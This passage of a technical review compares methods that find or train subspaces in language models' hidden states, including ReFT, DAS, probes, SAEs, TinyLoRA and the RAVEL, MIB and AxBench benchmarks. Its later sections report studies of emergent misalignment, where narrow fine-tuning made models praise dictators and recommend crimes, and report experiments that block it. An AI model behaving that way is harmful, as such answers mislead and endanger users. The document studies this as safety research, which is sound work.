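If trained edits succeed in so many places, good task accuracy may not require a special subspace either. One could test this by freezing LoReFT's R at random values and training only W and b, but the variants that *ReFT* compares on arithmetic all train the subspace. Patching a small random subspace usually has almost no effect, but LoReFT might still do well with a random R because it can insert values as large as the task requires.

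Studies of weight updates come close to this experiment. In 2018, Chunyuan Li and colleagues measured the "intrinsic dimension" of a task, the smallest number of parameters needed to learn it when training can change the weights only within a random subspace. Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2020 and found that fine-tuning has a low intrinsic dimension.

VeRA, a later method, freezes two random matrices and trains only vectors that rescale them. *ReFT* reports that, on six language-understanding tasks with RoBERTa-large, VeRA and LoRA both averaged 87.8 and LoReFT averaged 88.0. On the smaller RoBERTa-base, VeRA averaged 85.2, LoRA 86.6 and LoReFT 83.6. Training still has some influence on the subspace through the rescaling, so these results don't test a purely random subspace. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) lists random projections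 as one of four ways to choose such frozen matrices, and argues that the choice matters because it fixes the "vocabulary" available to the trained part.

In the most extreme case, training has almost nothing to choose. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which changes a weight matrix M as follows:

M + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of M and describe the directions along which M acts most strongly, of which the method usually keeps only the top two. The P matrices are random and frozen, so training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many layers can share.

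Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, with 13 trained parameters. The size of the gain is unclear, because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. The average over six math benchmarks, which is more informative, rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and to 55.2% when all 7.6 billion were trained.

The 13 trained numbers set only the strength of 13 changes that were fixed before training began, and are too few to specify a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Most of the improvement on these benchmarks therefore did not depend on searching for the right subspace. But the subspace was not arbitrary, because it came from each matrix's strongest directions.

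The result also depends on the training method and the model. Supervised training with 13 parameters reached 83% on GSM8K, compared with 91% for reinforcement learning, and Llama models barely improved with fewer than five parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have the necessary knowledge and need only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. They also note that Qwen may have seen similar problems during its original training.

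In *How Low Can You Go* (October 2026), Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues extended the experiment to ten models from four families. When they trained at most four numbers, they could replace gradient descent with a search that tries different settings and counts correct answers. Overall, this search matched or exceeded the gains from reinforcement learning, using about 30% of the compute. Adjusting a few numbers can therefore be enough to find a good edit, which is very different from discovering where a model represents a concept.

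### A task that needs a particular subspace

Some networks do need a specific subspace. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) studied small networks that learn to combine permutations of five objects. These networks show grokking, meaning they memorise their training examples long before they generalise to new ones. The median network had memorised its examples by step 390 but did not generalise until step 64,050.

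Before any training, Jeong and colleagues used the symmetry of the task to calculate which subspace the networks should end up using. It has 16 of the 120 input dimensions. A network restricted to this subspace from the start generalised after 150 steps, but one restricted to a subspace that shows only whether each permutation is even or odd could not exceed an accuracy of 1 in 60 over all pairs, however long it trained. Moving an ordinary network's embeddings towards the predicted subspace during training made it generalise earlier, while an equally large move towards a random subspace barely helped.

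The contrast with TinyLoRA probably comes from what each network already has. The small networks start with no knowledge of the task, and the restriction removes information at the input, so later layers have no way to recover it. A pretrained language model can already do much of the task, and an edit only has to trigger or strengthen what is there. (Whether fine-tuning generally works by reusing existing directions is a separate question.)

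The grokking study also has evidence that LoReFT lacks. The subspace was predicted from the task alone, and networks trained without intervention ended with a median of 90.5% of their embeddings' squared length inside it, compared with about 13% by chance.

### What *ReFT* claims about interpretability

*ReFT* concludes that a linear subspace spread over many neurons "can achieve generalised control over a vast number of tasks". Its method, LoReFT, trained Llama-2 7B to follow instructions by editing the model's representations at a few positions. An AI judge preferred the resulting answers to those of an older OpenAI model 85.6% of the time, compared with 80.9% after full fine-tuning. The paper presents its conclusion as a serious challenge to research that interprets neurons one at a time, since a neuron may have different roles in different contexts. However, a subspace can control a task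 after training without having had any role in that task before.

The paper also calls LoReFT more interpretable than other efficient fine-tuning methods. Its most relevant experiment splits an eight-dimensional subspace in half and trains one half to complete sentences in German and the other to follow instructions. With both halves active, the model answered English questions in German. This suggests that separately trained subspaces can work together, but the paper gives only a few sample answers and no measurements.

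Its memorisation tests are better evidence of what training can construct. A stripped-down LoReFT, which used 4,097 trained numbers to set one coordinate of one hidden state to a constant, made LLaMA-7B recite the first 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The model did much worse on a scrambled version of the book, so it had probably memorised some of the text already. But the same kind of edit could also make it produce up to 128 random tokens in order and, in another test, link up to 256 arbitrary labels to random tokens.

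*ReFT* treats the test with labels as evidence that token identities overlap in the hidden state and that a learned direction can partly separate them. That may be right, but nothing in the model's earlier training would have linked these labels to these tokens. The edit must have created the associations, even if it used the model's existing representations of the tokens.

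## How learned subspaces compare with probes and dictionary features

Probes and differences of means are computed from hidden states and labels, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained on hidden states alone. None of these methods uses the model's output, so if one of them finds nearly the same direction as DAS or ReFT, that is evidence that intervention training discovered the direction rather than created it. The strength of this evidence depends on how similarity is measured and how much similarity would be expected by chance.

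### Cosines, principal angles and chance

The usual measure of similarity between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. If one direction is fixed and the other is drawn at random from a space with d dimensions, the squared cosine averages 1/d, because the squares of a random unit vector's d coordinates sum to one and all have the same average. A typical cosine between unrelated directions is therefore about 1/√d. With 4,096 dimensions this is 1/64, or about 0.016, so even a cosine of 0.2 is far above chance. The cosine of 0.78 between the DAS and gradient directions in GPT-2 Small was about 22 times the chance level for that model.

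Larger subspaces need one angle per dimension. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. If the orthonormal rows of R₁ and R₂ span the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of R₁R₂ᵀ. The average of their squares is the overlap:

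overlap = (cos² θ₁ + cos² θ₂ + … + cos² θₖ) / k

Two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of k/d, which is 0.4% for 16 dimensions out of 4,096. This chance level matters more for large subspaces. A floor and a wall meet in a line, so their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees and their overlap is 50%, which is less than the 67% average for two random planes in three dimensions. Dalton's search for the carry selected subspaces with over 2,100 of 4,096 dimensions, and two random subspaces of that size would overlap by about half on average.

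One can also measure how much of a single direction lies inside a subspace. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) calls this share coverage and measures it for a sentiment direction and the span of eight emotion directions. A random eight-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space would cover about 0.2% of the sentiment direction on average.

These chance levels assume that every direction is equally likely. But hidden states vary far more along some directions than others, so the agreement between two methods fitted to the same states can exceed these levels for reasons unrelated to the concept. Repeating the fit with shuffled labels would give a stricter baseline.

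The reference direction can also vary with the text used to compute it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports moral directions computed as differences of means between morally loaded and neutral text. The direction from fables had a cosine of 0.53 with a pooled moral direction, and the direction from everyday judgements had a cosine of only 0.36. If two references for the same concept can differ this much, a cosine of 0.5 with one of them is weak evidence that a learned direction is wrong.

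### What a cosine leaves out

Cosine similarity weights every coordinate of the hidden state equally, but later layers do not. Suppose a state has two coordinates and later layers read only the first. The directions (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87) have a cosine of −0.5, yet adding either to the state has the same effect on the output. If later layers read only the second coordinate instead, adding (0.995, 0.1) and adding (0.995, −0.1) have opposite effects, even though the two directions have a cosine of 0.98.

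The same happens with patches. In the three-neuron network, the third neuron's direction and the misleading diagonal are perpendicular, but patching either gives the same output for every pair of inputs. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports a similar result in 13 language models. Six moral systems each had their own direction within a shared low-dimensional subspace, yet one system's direction could substitute for another's in interventions, though the substitution worked better one way than the other.

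High cosines are the more serious problem when agreement is used as evidence, because a DAS direction can closely resemble a difference of means and still work through a pathway that the model does not use. The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between the change in the state and the gradient. When those two are 80 degrees apart, its cosine with the change in the state is 0.77. At 90 degrees, where it mixes a disconnected direction with a dormant one, the cosine is still 0.71, which is 45 times the chance level in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

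### Sentiment directions in GPT-2 Small

Tigges and colleagues made the most direct comparison between DAS and simpler methods. They used five methods to fit a sentiment direction to the hidden states of positive and negative adjectives in template film reviews. Two of the methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and K-means clustering, used no labels. PCA takes the direction along which the states vary most, and K-means splits the states into two groups and takes the line between their centres.

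The table gives each direction's cosine similarity with the DAS direction in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. The last column comes from a separate test on ordinary web text in the same layer. Tigges and colleagues took the tokens with the most extreme values along each direction and checked how often GPT-4 agreed that they were positive or negative.

| Direction | Cosine with DAS | Angle | Agreement with GPT-4 |
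|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 1 | 0° | 86% |
| Linear probe | 0.871 | 29° | 89% |
| Difference of means | 0.869 | 30° | 80% |
| PCA | 0.799 | 37° | 81% |
| K-means | 0.726 | 43° | 78% |
| Random | 0.024 | 89° | – |

Tigges and colleagues conclude that the directions are all "noisy approximations of the same singular direction". The cosines between them are far above chance, which is about 0.036 in this model. But the dataset made agreement likely, because the adjectives were chosen to be either positive or negative. Sentiment is therefore the main systematic difference between the states, and even methods without labels find it. Agreement is also easier to get at the first layer, because the state there still largely reflects the word itself.

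The table also shows that a small difference in angle can matter. The probe and the difference of means are less than 8 degrees apart (cosine 0.991), yet they differ by nine percentage points in the last column.

The methods differed more in their effects on the output. On real film reviews in Pythia-1.4b, patching the DAS direction flipped 53.5% of the model's answers, compared with 17.4% for the difference of means, 16.8% for the probe and 14.8% for K-means. These results don't correspond directly to the cosines in the table, because they come from a different model and from each method's best layer. Still, methods that Tigges and colleagues treat as nearly interchangeable can differ by a factor of three in their effects.

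### Detection and steering on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison that measures separately how well a direction detects a concept and how well it steers the output. It tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each concept, another language model wrote responses that contain it, and the Gemma model's ordinary responses served as negative examples. The detection test also had harder negative examples, in which the other language model used a related word in a sense that does not fit the concept.

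ReFT-r1 is a rank-one version of ReFT that uses a single vector w both to read from hidden states and to write to them, whereas LoReFT can read from one direction and write to another. ReFT-r1 scores every hidden state h in a text by h·w, sets negative scores to zero, and averages the k highest. During training, it adds this average times w to each state. The objective makes responses that contain the concept more probable and pushes all but the k highest scores towards zero.

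The detection score below is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. For steering, a language model rated each response on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings and runs from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
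| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The first three methods show no statistically significant difference in how well they detect concepts, but ReFT-r1 steers more than twice as well as a difference of means and more than five times as well as a probe. Training for an effect on the output evidently finds a direction, or at least a component of one, that detection alone doesn't determine.

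The high detection scores are weaker evidence about the model than they look, because a classifier that only counts words, with no access to the hidden states, scored 0.914. The ordinary negative examples came from a different language model than the positive ones, so a detector could partly rely on differences in how the two models write. Wu and colleagues included the word counter because generated text has such statistical biases.

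The SAE results need similar caution, because much of the initial gap in detection came from poor labels. The researchers took each concept from an automatically written label for an SAE feature, then used that feature to detect the concept. When they instead used the training examples to pick the best feature, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Steering did not improve, so a feature that detects a concept well is not necessarily a good place to intervene.

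### ReFT directions that hardly detect anything

ReFT-r1 detects concepts well because it is trained to find a direction that works for both detection and steering. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary rank-one ReFT, which has no such requirement. They trained it on 11 tasks in four models, with ten examples per task, then checked whether the direction it writes to could detect the concept behind the task. For each layer, they projected the last token's state onto the direction and fitted a classifier to the resulting number.

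Averaged over layers and tasks, the ReFT directions were 68 to 74% accurate, depending on the model. Random directions reached 66 to 68%, and directions extracted from a probe reached 93 to 97%. The cosines between ReFT and probe directions were 0.01 to 0.02, about what would be expected by chance in states of this size. The cosines between LoRA and ReFT were 0.01 to 0.14, although both were trained on the same examples to produce the same outputs.

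This is good evidence that a useful ReFT direction need not resemble the direction along which the model's states differ, but weaker evidence that ReFT ignores the model's own representation. The test covered only the direction ReFT writes along, and rank-one ReFT also learns a vector that reads the state and determines how strongly to write. Ten examples may also be too few to single out one direction among many that would work.

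A further experiment comes close to the missing test of LoReFT with a frozen subspace. The steering method that Hsu and colleagues propose keeps a direction d fixed and trains only a vector c and a constant c₀:

h + (c·h + c₀) d

At rank one, this is the same set of edits that LoReFT can make with R frozen at d. Across the four models, average accuracy on the 11 tasks was 59 to 88% with directions from a probe and 47 to 72% with random directions. The same random directions reached only 23 to 36% when every state received the same fixed amount. A single neuron in each layer worked about as well as a random direction.

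On six of the tasks, including math problems and translation, random directions were competitive with the probe's directions. Learning when and how strongly to apply a direction was therefore enough for much of the steering, and the choice of direction added a smaller but consistent gain. The method edits every layer and every token, so the result doesn't show that one random direction at one layer would be enough.

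### Moral framing and the model's verdict

A direction can also be easy to decode but almost unrelated to a particular output. In *Decoded but Unused* (2026), Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz studied 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, each written in two versions, one sympathetic to the person who acted and one condemning them. They asked the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B whether the action was justified, and measured the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No".

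| | Original training only | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy for the framing, best layer | 92% | 97% |
| Change in "Yes" minus "No" between framings | 0.04 | 12.18 |
| Cosine of framing and verdict directions, layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The framing direction is the difference of means between the two versions of the dilemmas. The verdict direction is the difference between the output weights for "Yes" and "No". In the original model, the two are almost perpendicular at every layer. Their cosine is hardly larger than the cosine between the framing direction and unrelated word pairs such as "cat" and "dog", which averaged at most 0.03 at any layer. A probe would easily find the framing in this model, although the framing has no measurable effect on the verdict.

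The low cosine alone would not have shown that the original model does not use the framing. In the instruction-tuned model, Konrad and colleagues took a four-dimensional framing subspace at layer 20 and made it exactly perpendicular to the verdict direction. Deleting this subspace still removed 82% of the difference between the framings, compared with at most 23% for 20 random subspaces. Deleting the verdict direction at the same layer removed only 20%. Later layers can evidently turn a signal that is perpendicular to the output weights into one that is not. The original model's verdict barely changed, which is better evidence that it does not use the framing for the verdict, but the framing may well affect other words that the model predicts.

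The size of the cosine did not predict the size of the effect either. The highest cosine in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 0.25, close to Gemma's 0.31, but the verdict moved by 3.6 in Llama and 12.2 in Gemma. *Shingeki no Features*, a related project on the *Attack on Titan* dilemmas, found that steering Gemma 3 4B along the average framing direction recovered less than 5% of the difference in verdicts. A difference of means is therefore a poor proxy for the mechanism by which framing affects the verdict, and a learned subspace with a low cosine to it could be closer to that mechanism.

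### What RAVEL rewards

Comparisons with dictionary features mostly rely on benchmark scores instead of angles. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. Suppose a researcher wants to find the subspace for a city's continent in Llama 2 7B. Patching that subspace from "Tokyo" into "Paris is in the continent of" should change the answer to "Asia", while patching it into "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

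The first kind of test gives a cause score, the second gives an isolation score, and the overall score is their average. Of the six claims about a model's own concept, RAVEL tests effect, selectivity and generality, the last on entities or prompt templates not used in the fitting.

| Method | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| SAE features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
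| Probe-based subspace | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Selected neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS trained on both scores | 60.1% | 65.6% |

An intervention that does nothing would average 50% if the model answers all the test prompts correctly on its own, because it would score 0% on cause and 100% on isolation. The SAE features scored slightly below this baseline, and ordinary DAS scored only modestly above it. One reason for the low SAE score is that an SAE rebuilds the hidden state imperfectly, so using it can disturb the model even before anyone changes a feature. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the larger this reconstruction error is, the less faithful the method is to the model.

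The methods also differ in what they optimise. The SAE learned 16,384 features by reconstructing states from Wikipedia sentences, and a linear classifier then picked the features that predict an attribute. Ordinary DAS optimised the cause score directly, while the multi-task version optimised both scores. Training for both explains much of the multi-task version's lead, and it is also a sensible way to look for a selective subspace.

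All five supervised methods had trouble separating the same pairs of attributes, such as a city's country and its language, or its latitude and longitude. They could, however, separate language from continent. Their training objectives differed, so the shared difficulty probably comes from how Llama 2 stores the difficult pairs.

### Neurons, SAE features and DAS on MIB

*MIB* is a more favourable test of dictionary features because it selects them by their effect. It trains a mask to choose which SAE features to swap so that the patched model matches the hypothesised algorithm. The same procedure chooses among plain neurons, the individual entries of the hidden state. DAS instead trains the directions themselves. Scores for the tasks below are interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) averaged over the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with the best layer's score in brackets.

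| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS did best overall, but not in every setting. For the carry in Gemma-2 2B, its best layer reached 35%, compared with 44% for SAE features and 43% for neurons, though *MIB* describes all the results in that setting as at chance.

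DAS's lead is hard to interpret because DAS has more freedom than the other methods. A mask can only choose among existing directions, while DAS can combine the entries of the state in any proportion. That freedom would also let DAS build a pathway through a dormant direction, which IIA doesn't penalise. *MIB* treats the DAS score as an upper reference for methods that learn features without supervision, and calls DAS's good result unsurprising.

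The comparison between SAE features and neurons is better controlled, since both were selected by the same procedure. SAE features were no better than neurons overall, and they were worse for all three variables in the table. If a dictionary had isolated the variables these tasks depend on, swapping a few of its features should have been easier than swapping a set of neurons. The SAEs came from public collections trained on general text, so a dictionary trained on more relevant text might do better. The variables could also be too coarse for a dictionary, which might split "the right answer is in third place" across many features.

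### Starting a fine-tuning subspace from a dictionary

One way to connect the two approaches is to start fine-tuning from dictionary features and observe how the directions change during training. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* to make models refuse harmful requests. They compared SAE activations on safe and unsafe responses and built a subspace from the directions of the features that differed most. LoRA's update is a product of two matrices, BA, and the columns of B determine which directions it can write to. They initialized B from this subspace instead of from its usual values.

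With 16 directions per edited matrix, the method reached a safety rate of up to 99.6% on Gemma-2-9B, 7.4 points above full fine-tuning. When the subspace was free to move, training rotated it about 41 to 54 degrees from its starting point, and keeping it near that point reduced performance somewhat. If all the principal angles were in that range, the final subspace would overlap with the dictionary's by 35 to 57%, compared with about 0.4% by chance.

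Training moved the subspace away from the dictionary directions it started from, but a good part of the overlap remained. It is unclear how strongly this overlap supports the dictionary, because gradient descent tends to stay near its starting point, and a random starting subspace would also be partly preserved. Repeating the training from random subspaces and measuring how far they rotate would show whether training preserves the dictionary's directions more than random ones.

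Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for dictionaries. They measure the error between two subspaces U and V as ‖P_U − P_V‖, the size of the difference between their projection matrices. If the true safety subspace has r dimensions, a difference of means has an error of √(r − 1) no matter how much data one collects, whereas the error of the SAE method can become arbitrarily small.

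The first half of this result comes from counting dimensions. A single direction cannot cover 16 dimensions, so its error is √15, or about 3.9, even if it lies entirely inside the right subspace. The second half assumes that each concept activates its own SAE feature and that this feature's direction is close to the concept's true direction. A sceptic about dictionaries would want evidence for exactly these assumptions.

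### Are dictionaries a fair standard?

An SAE's training objective doesn't depend on whether later layers use a feature, so the SAE can learn a feature for a direction that varies with the input but is disconnected from later computation as easily as for one the model uses. Using few features at a time doesn't guarantee the right units either. For example, a dictionary may represent three colours and three shapes as nine colour-shape combinations. Wu and colleagues, in *AxBench*, call the evaluation of SAEs an open problem because there is no true list of features to compare them with.

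Dictionaries can still help check a learned subspace. A dormant direction hardly varies on ordinary text, so an SAE trained on such text is unlikely to learn a feature for it. If the dictionary can't represent a large part of a DAS direction, that part may be the dormant component of a misleading patch. The gap could also come from errors in the dictionary, so further tests would be needed to tell which.

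Supporters of dictionaries often point out that SAEs trained on separate models find matching features, which would suggest that the features reflect the task or the data rather than one SAE. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on a tiny transformer and nine Pythia-70m models trained from different random seeds. The dictionaries matched by the usual measure. About 98% of features had a counterpart in another seed's dictionary with a cosine above 0.5, and in Pythia the average best-match cosine was 0.91 to 0.93.

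But when McCann used one model's SAE dictionary to rebuild another model's hidden states, the result was worse than always predicting the average state. McCann then fitted a single rotation to one batch of hidden states from both models and applied it to the second model's states. After this, the first model's SAE rebuilt them almost as well as its own, with a loss of at most 0.025 in the share of variance explained. The rotation was as large as a random one would be. This suggests that the two models' states have much the same arrangement, but in unrelated coordinates.

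The matching cosines are then hard to explain. If one model's coordinates are a random rotation of the other's, the features' directions should have rotated too, and their cosines should be small. McCann's explanation is that the SAEs' decoder directions are aligned while their encoder directions are not. Alternatively, the matches may come partly from how the SAEs were initialised. Either way, a high cosine between features from separately trained models is poor evidence that the models share those features. Successful transfer after a rotation is better evidence, although it concerns how states are arranged and not what later layers use. Nobody has yet repeated it on models with more than 10 billion parameters.

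The same caution applies to DAS subspaces from separately trained models. A researcher should align the models with a rotation fitted to their hidden states before computing the overlap. Fitting the rotation to the subspaces themselves would be useless, because any two subspaces of equal dimension can be rotated to coincide.

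## Training that reuses directions the model already has

An intervention can be a form of fine-tuning and still use the model's own concepts. To check this, a researcher can look for the direction in the original model and then fine-tune with that direction blocked. If the learning relies on this existing direction, blocking it should prevent the new behaviour, and adding it to the original model should produce the behaviour without training. The second test gives weaker evidence, because adding a dormant direction can also change the output.

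### A subspace found before fine-tuning

The most direct test of this kind concerns emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning on bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code and the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code in the training data as material for a security course.

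Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the cause of emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before fine-tuning it. The model answered questions about medicine, finance, sports and code under a neutral prompt. Nadaf then ran each answer through the model twice, once after a description of the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the writer as careful and helpful. The answer's words were the same both times, so only the description could make the hidden states differ. For each domain, Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of this difference.

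The persona subspaces for the four domains overlapped by 51% on average, compared with 0.08% for random ones. This overlap might reflect style, since a reckless writer may also write differently, so Nadaf built subspaces for style contrasts such as formal against casual. The style subspaces overlapped even more across domains (80%), but only 18% of the shared persona subspace lay inside the shared style subspace, so the two are related but mostly distinct.

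Nadaf saved a version of the persona subspace for each of three middle layers and then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice. During this training, every state h at those layers became

h − RᵀRh

where the rows of R are the subspace's directions. This sets the state's coordinates in the subspace to zero, and it also stops the training signal from reaching earlier layers through them. Nadaf removed the edit before testing, so the results show what the weights had learned without the subspace. Another language model judged the answers, and only coherent ones could count as misaligned.

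| Condition | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the persona subspace removed | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning with a random subspace removed | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona direction added at 20% of a typical state's length | 5.6% |
| The same at 25% | 19.8% |
| The same at 30% | 45.4% |
| No fine-tuning, random direction added at any of these strengths | 0.0% |

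The block also worked when training included a second pass through the data: 0.02% of answers were misaligned, compared with 25.3% after ordinary training of the same length. But when Nadaf removed the subspace from an already fine-tuned model only while it generated answers, misalignment fell by just 36%. The fine-tuned model may have other ways to express what it learned, or removing the subspace this late may be less effective.

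Nadaf also prevented the trained updates from writing along the persona subspace, without editing the states directly. Misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Perhaps the updates changed the state in other directions, and the original weights in later layers then moved it along the persona subspace. That would be a clear case of reuse, but Nadaf did not trace the effect through the layers.

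### What the random control leaves open

The random subspace had the same number of dimensions as the persona subspace, but the model uses it much less. Removing any heavily used subspace might therefore have blocked the learning. Nadaf acknowledges that no control matched the persona subspace in amount of use, and that the experiment drew only one random subspace. The three training runs repeated the fine-tuning with that same random subspace.

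The edit could also have damaged the model's general behaviour as an assistant, since the persona subspace overlaps with a direction that tracks the assistant role (average cosine 0.565). Nadaf repeated the experiment after removing this overlap, and misalignment was still 0.0%. The answers were also slightly more coherent than after ordinary fine-tuning.

The blocked model did not learn to give risky financial advice either. The share of finance answers that matched the training fell from 90% to zero. But Nadaf scored both outcomes on the same alignment scale, so an edit that made every answer better aligned would lower this share too. The experiment therefore can't show whether the subspace carries misalignment in particular or the ability to represent any bad character. On the discovery reading, the learning would depend on something already present in either case, but the concept might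 be broader than misalignment.

Nadaf also found that the first training update on insecure code raised the relative probability of misaligned answers slightly more than the first update on the same code with an educational framing. However, ordinary harmless chat data had a stronger effect than the insecure code, by a measure that ignores the size of the update. Much of this early change evidently has nothing to do with bad intent, so the blocking experiment is better evidence. All these results come from one model that had already been trained as an assistant, and Nadaf leaves open whether that training or pretraining created the subspace.

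### Partial replications

Drake and Eberstadt (2026) ran a similar blocking experiment on a larger model in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code while removing a misalignment direction from its late layers. Across three training runs, 0.8 to 2.0% of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1 to 10.0% when they removed a random direction. In the one run for which they report insecure-code rates, the model still wrote insecure code almost as often as the control (8.0% against 10.4%).

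This replication gives weaker evidence that the direction existed before fine-tuning, because Drake and Eberstadt computed it from the answers of fine-tuned models. They could detect it in the original pretrained model, and adding it there produced some misalignment. But when they added it to the instruction-tuned model without further fine-tuning, none of 800 answers were misaligned. A second direction, built in that same model from contrasting prompts and added at the same strength, produced misalignment in 11.5% of answers.

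Removing this second direction from a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice did not reduce misalignment, but removing that model's own direction roughly halved it. The test was limited because removing the second direction at every layer made the answers incoherent. Still, a direction from the untouched model can produce a behaviour even if fine-tuning relies on a different one.

The training method also matters. LoRA on insecure code made 3.4% of the instruction-tuned model's answers misaligned, while full fine-tuning on the same data made 0.3% misaligned. LoRA's weight changes also lay along the misalignment direction 3.7 times as much as expected by chance, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small update uses the existing direction as a shortcut, while full fine-tuning has enough freedom to build a separate solution for the code. If so, low-rank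 methods would be more likely to reuse directions the model already has. When the training data was bad medical advice, though, both methods made more than a fifth of answers misaligned.

Training can sometimes produce the behaviour even when a direction is blocked. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalised changes to a fixed set of internal features during fine-tuning, which reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95%. The misalignment returned with longer training, apparently through other features or layers. Drake and Eberstadt found that pushing states away from the misalignment direction during full fine-tuning on medical advice increased misalignment from 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter model. They think training compensated by moving further along the direction. A successful block is therefore good evidence that training normally uses the blocked direction or features, but not that it needs them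 to produce the behaviour.

### Shared components and different directions

If fine-tuning reuses existing structure, separate training runs from the same model should change some of the same parts. Haseeb and Tahir tested this in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) on three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. For each version, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far the head's new output moved the original model's state towards misalignment. The same three heads ranked in the top five for all three versions.

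They then replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model, and did the same for random heads in the same layers as a comparison.

| Version | Unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, but the selected heads outperformed all ten random sets for every version. The three shared heads could also partly substitute for each other across versions. This is decent evidence that the starting model influences where training makes changes.

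The three datasets are similar, however, and all consist of advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared more varied datasets. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing that model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%. A single direction is therefore unlikely to account for all emergent misalignment.

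Li and colleagues nevertheless found that the model's states before fine-tuning predict where misalignment will appear. They measured how far each test prompt's state was from the average state of the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to this average drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. So how the behaviour spreads depends on how the model already represented the prompts.

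Instructing a model to be evil did not consistently produce this pattern, so Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is not a general change of persona. This is a good reason to be careful with the name "persona subspace", but it doesn't undermine the blocking result. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models.

### Rank-one updates for reasoning

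Researchers have also tried to interpret trained directions one at a time. Ward, Riechers and Shai (*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. They used a rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible, which adds b(a·x) to the output of each weight matrix, where x is the matrix's input and a and b are trained vectors. The number a·x shows how active the update is on a given token.

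| Benchmark | Original model | Rank-one LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| MATH500 (math problems) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% |

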